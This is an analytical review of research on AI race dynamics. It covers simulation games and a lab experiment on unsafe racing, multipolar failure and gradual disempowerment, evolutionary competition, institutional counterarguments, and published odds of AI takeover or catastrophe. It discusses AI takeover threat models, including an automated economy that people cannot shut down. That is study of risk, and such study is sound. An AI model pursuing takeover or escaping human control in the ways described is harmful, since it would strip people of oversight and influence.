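There has never been a race to superintelligence, so researchers have tried simulating one to learn how people behave in it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Players usually form four teams, two for states (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team may take two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or blockading an island, and decides how to divide its AI research. All teams choose before learning what the others have done, and they can keep their choices secret.

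A human facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes with dice. The game uses "radically transformative AI" to mean AI that could change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, another dice roll determines whether it is safe.

Several teams often reached this level together on the last turn. Each then rolled separately, and the story ended badly if any of their AIs was unsafe. This is like the bottom row of the earlier alignment table, where all the AIs have to be aligned. If each roll had an 80% chance of success, three teams would all succeed only 51% of the time.

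The companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves until the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, though many of the players knew the dangers well.

The four teams tended to become two blocs, one American and one Chinese. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The threat of sabotage did not deter a bid for dominance in these games, though Hendrycks and colleagues hope it would. Teams agreed to slow down or build the AI together in only a few games, and usually at least one important team broke the agreement. Theft of research was common and sometimes put the blocs level just before the end.

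The games are better evidence of what could happen than of how often it would. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Many players belonged to groups already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences. The short format may also encourage betrayal, since players who know the game will end in ten minutes need not fear later retaliation. The lack of real casualties may have the same effect.

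In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report a laboratory experiment in which pairs of people raced for at least five rounds. After that, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but each unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. A player who always chose the unsafe option faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

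Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. A test of how much risk each person liked to take did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Those who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

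These patterns fit the fear of falling behind, but they come from an exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up chance results than a test planned in advance. The evidence on race position is also fragile. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't.

Real AI developers may be more reckless than the players in the experiment, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. A company that gets all the profit from moving faster but bears only a small part of the danger has even less reason to be careful. On the other hand, a company's engineers, directors and regulators might object, while the players decided alone.

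### Harm without a winner

Competition could ruin the future even without a war, an accident or a conqueror. Critch describes one way in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies start using AI to help their managers. Those that let it make more of the decisions grow faster, so their competitors do the same, until many companies run without people. These companies trade mostly with each other, too fast for anyone to follow. For example, a mine sells metal to a factory that makes machines for more mines. Every company keeps trying to produce more.

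Critch calls this network the production web. By the time people are sure it doesn't serve them, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot shut it down. It slowly uses up or destroys things people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. A company that held back would lose business to the others, so replacing one bad company or fixing one misaligned AI would not solve the problem.

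*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could similarly lose influence over the economy, culture and government. Today employers need workers, and states need the taxes that workers pay. If AI does nearly all the work, human wages may fall below the cost of living. A state could tax AI profits and support its citizens, but it would have less reason to listen to them. AI systems would also make more decisions about what to buy and build, so markets might gradually stop serving human preferences.

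Assadi generalizes the argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, other groups died out, moved away or took up farming too, without anyone having decided that humanity should farm.

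If competition lasts, a society that grows slightly slower than its rival can end up with a tiny share of their combined output. Suppose two societies start at the same size. One spends part of its income on art, leisure and care for the old, and grows by 3% a year. The other reinvests that money and grows by 4%. The first society's share of their combined output falls to about 28% after a century and 0.8% after five centuries, even if the other never attacks it. If AI made both economies grow much faster, the same change could take a few years.

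AI systems might also change as they compete. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The versions that work hardest would multiply, and traits that didn't help them work would disappear. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds might stop being conscious. If people later managed to stop the competition, the minds making decisions by then might want something nobody had wanted at the start.

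In recent history, competition does not seem to have forced countries to give up inefficient practices. Many restrict nuclear power more than coal or oil, although Assadi thinks they could become more competitive by relaxing the restrictions. He argues that the last few centuries were unusual. Incomes far above subsistence have given people room for such choices, and technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate every practice that is inefficient under current conditions. If progress slowed and populations grew until most people were poor again, there would be less room for choice.

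Assadi sees three ways out. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that help in competition. Separate powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them. If one of these is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

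*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier solutions have failed. With illustrative values of 50%, 60% and 70%, the minimum is 21%. To get below 1% with three equal factors, each would have to be under about 22%. Extinction or an AI takeover could come first, so Assadi multiplies the result by the chance that neither does.

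The formula gives a minimum only if, without these three solutions, competition would decide the future. Groups that care about art or leisure might, for example, compete as hard as anyone until they were safe, then enjoy the results. Assadi doesn't claim that an evolutionary future would be bad. Competition has produced much that people value, and attempts to stop it might be dangerous, since a world government could become a tyranny.

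### Markets, law and votes

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), think writers on these dangers underestimate ordinary institutions. Marx correctly saw that early industry pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee how markets and voters would respond. Goldstein and Salib expect democracies with market economies to adapt to AI too, although this may require large reforms.

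A democracy whose workers lose their jobs will probably tax AI and share the money, because voters will want an income. Citizens could then remain the main customers of an economy in which AI does most of the work. As long as they do, companies have to make what citizens want, which would keep the production web tied to human needs.

They also reject the comparison between a country living on AI profits and an oil state that can ignore its citizens. The theory about oil states applies when the money comes from outside the domestic economy and only a few people are needed to collect it. If citizens own the AI, the government needs their cooperation to collect taxes, and they can threaten to stop production. If a single private company owned all the AI, an elected leader could win votes by taxing or seizing the company and sharing the proceeds. They consider a single government-owned AI a very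 different case.

People might even keep well-paid work. Suppose an AI can do in one minute what a person does in an hour. If that minute of AI time could earn $60 elsewhere, an employer might pay the person up to $60 for the hour. If AI time became so plentiful that the minute was worth only 60 cents, the person's hour would be worth 60 cents too. Wages could rise as AI time became more valuable, provided there was enough other valuable work for AI to do. Goldstein and Salib warn that this effect reverses if AI competes with people for scarce things that people need to live.

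Elections would need protection too. If every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that simply follow their owners' wishes, or limiting AIs' share of the vote.

These replies give good reasons to doubt that ordinary people in a working democracy would lose their influence without resisting. They give less reason to expect democracy to survive once AI can do the work of soldiers and police, because voters could no longer count on soldiers refusing to fire on them. The replies also apply best within a single country, since the seven institutions have no common electorate that could tax them all. Goldstein and Salib admit that seizing an AI company would slow growth, so a government that feared a faster-growing rival might decide not to do it. Assadi's problem would then return between countries,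 even if each had solved it at home.

### The published odds

Few writers have estimated the odds of dominance versus a balance. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* puts them at about 17% for a unipolar outcome, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for existential catastrophe. It bases these figures on two guesses about what the leading project will attempt and two about how the attempt will end.

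The leading project has a two-thirds chance of seeking a unipolar outcome, and that attempt has a one-quarter chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of both is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or 17%. The project has a one-third chance of seeking a multipolar outcome instead, and that attempt has a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe. The chance of both is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25%. That leaves a 7/12, or 58%, chance of catastrophe.

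All four inputs are one author's judgement, with no data or model behind them. Changing any one of them moves the result a lot.

| Inputs | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17% | 25% | 58% |
| Unipolar attempts are half as likely | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| Unipolar attempts avoid catastrophe half the time | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Multipolar attempts avoid it only a quarter of the time | 17% | 8% | 75% |

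The author evidently thinks that seeking a multipolar outcome is much safer, giving it a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 25% for seeking a unipolar one. But the 75% also covers joint projects and treaties, so we can infer little from it about the safety of a long rivalry. The 25% is low partly because the author expects a project that seeks dominance to cut corners to beat its rivals. Asked about this in the comments, the author predicted that AI would most likely take over while nations were trying to beat each other or failing to coordinate. On that view, much of the danger in seeking dominance comes from the competition, and a leader too far ahead to fear its rivals could be more careful.
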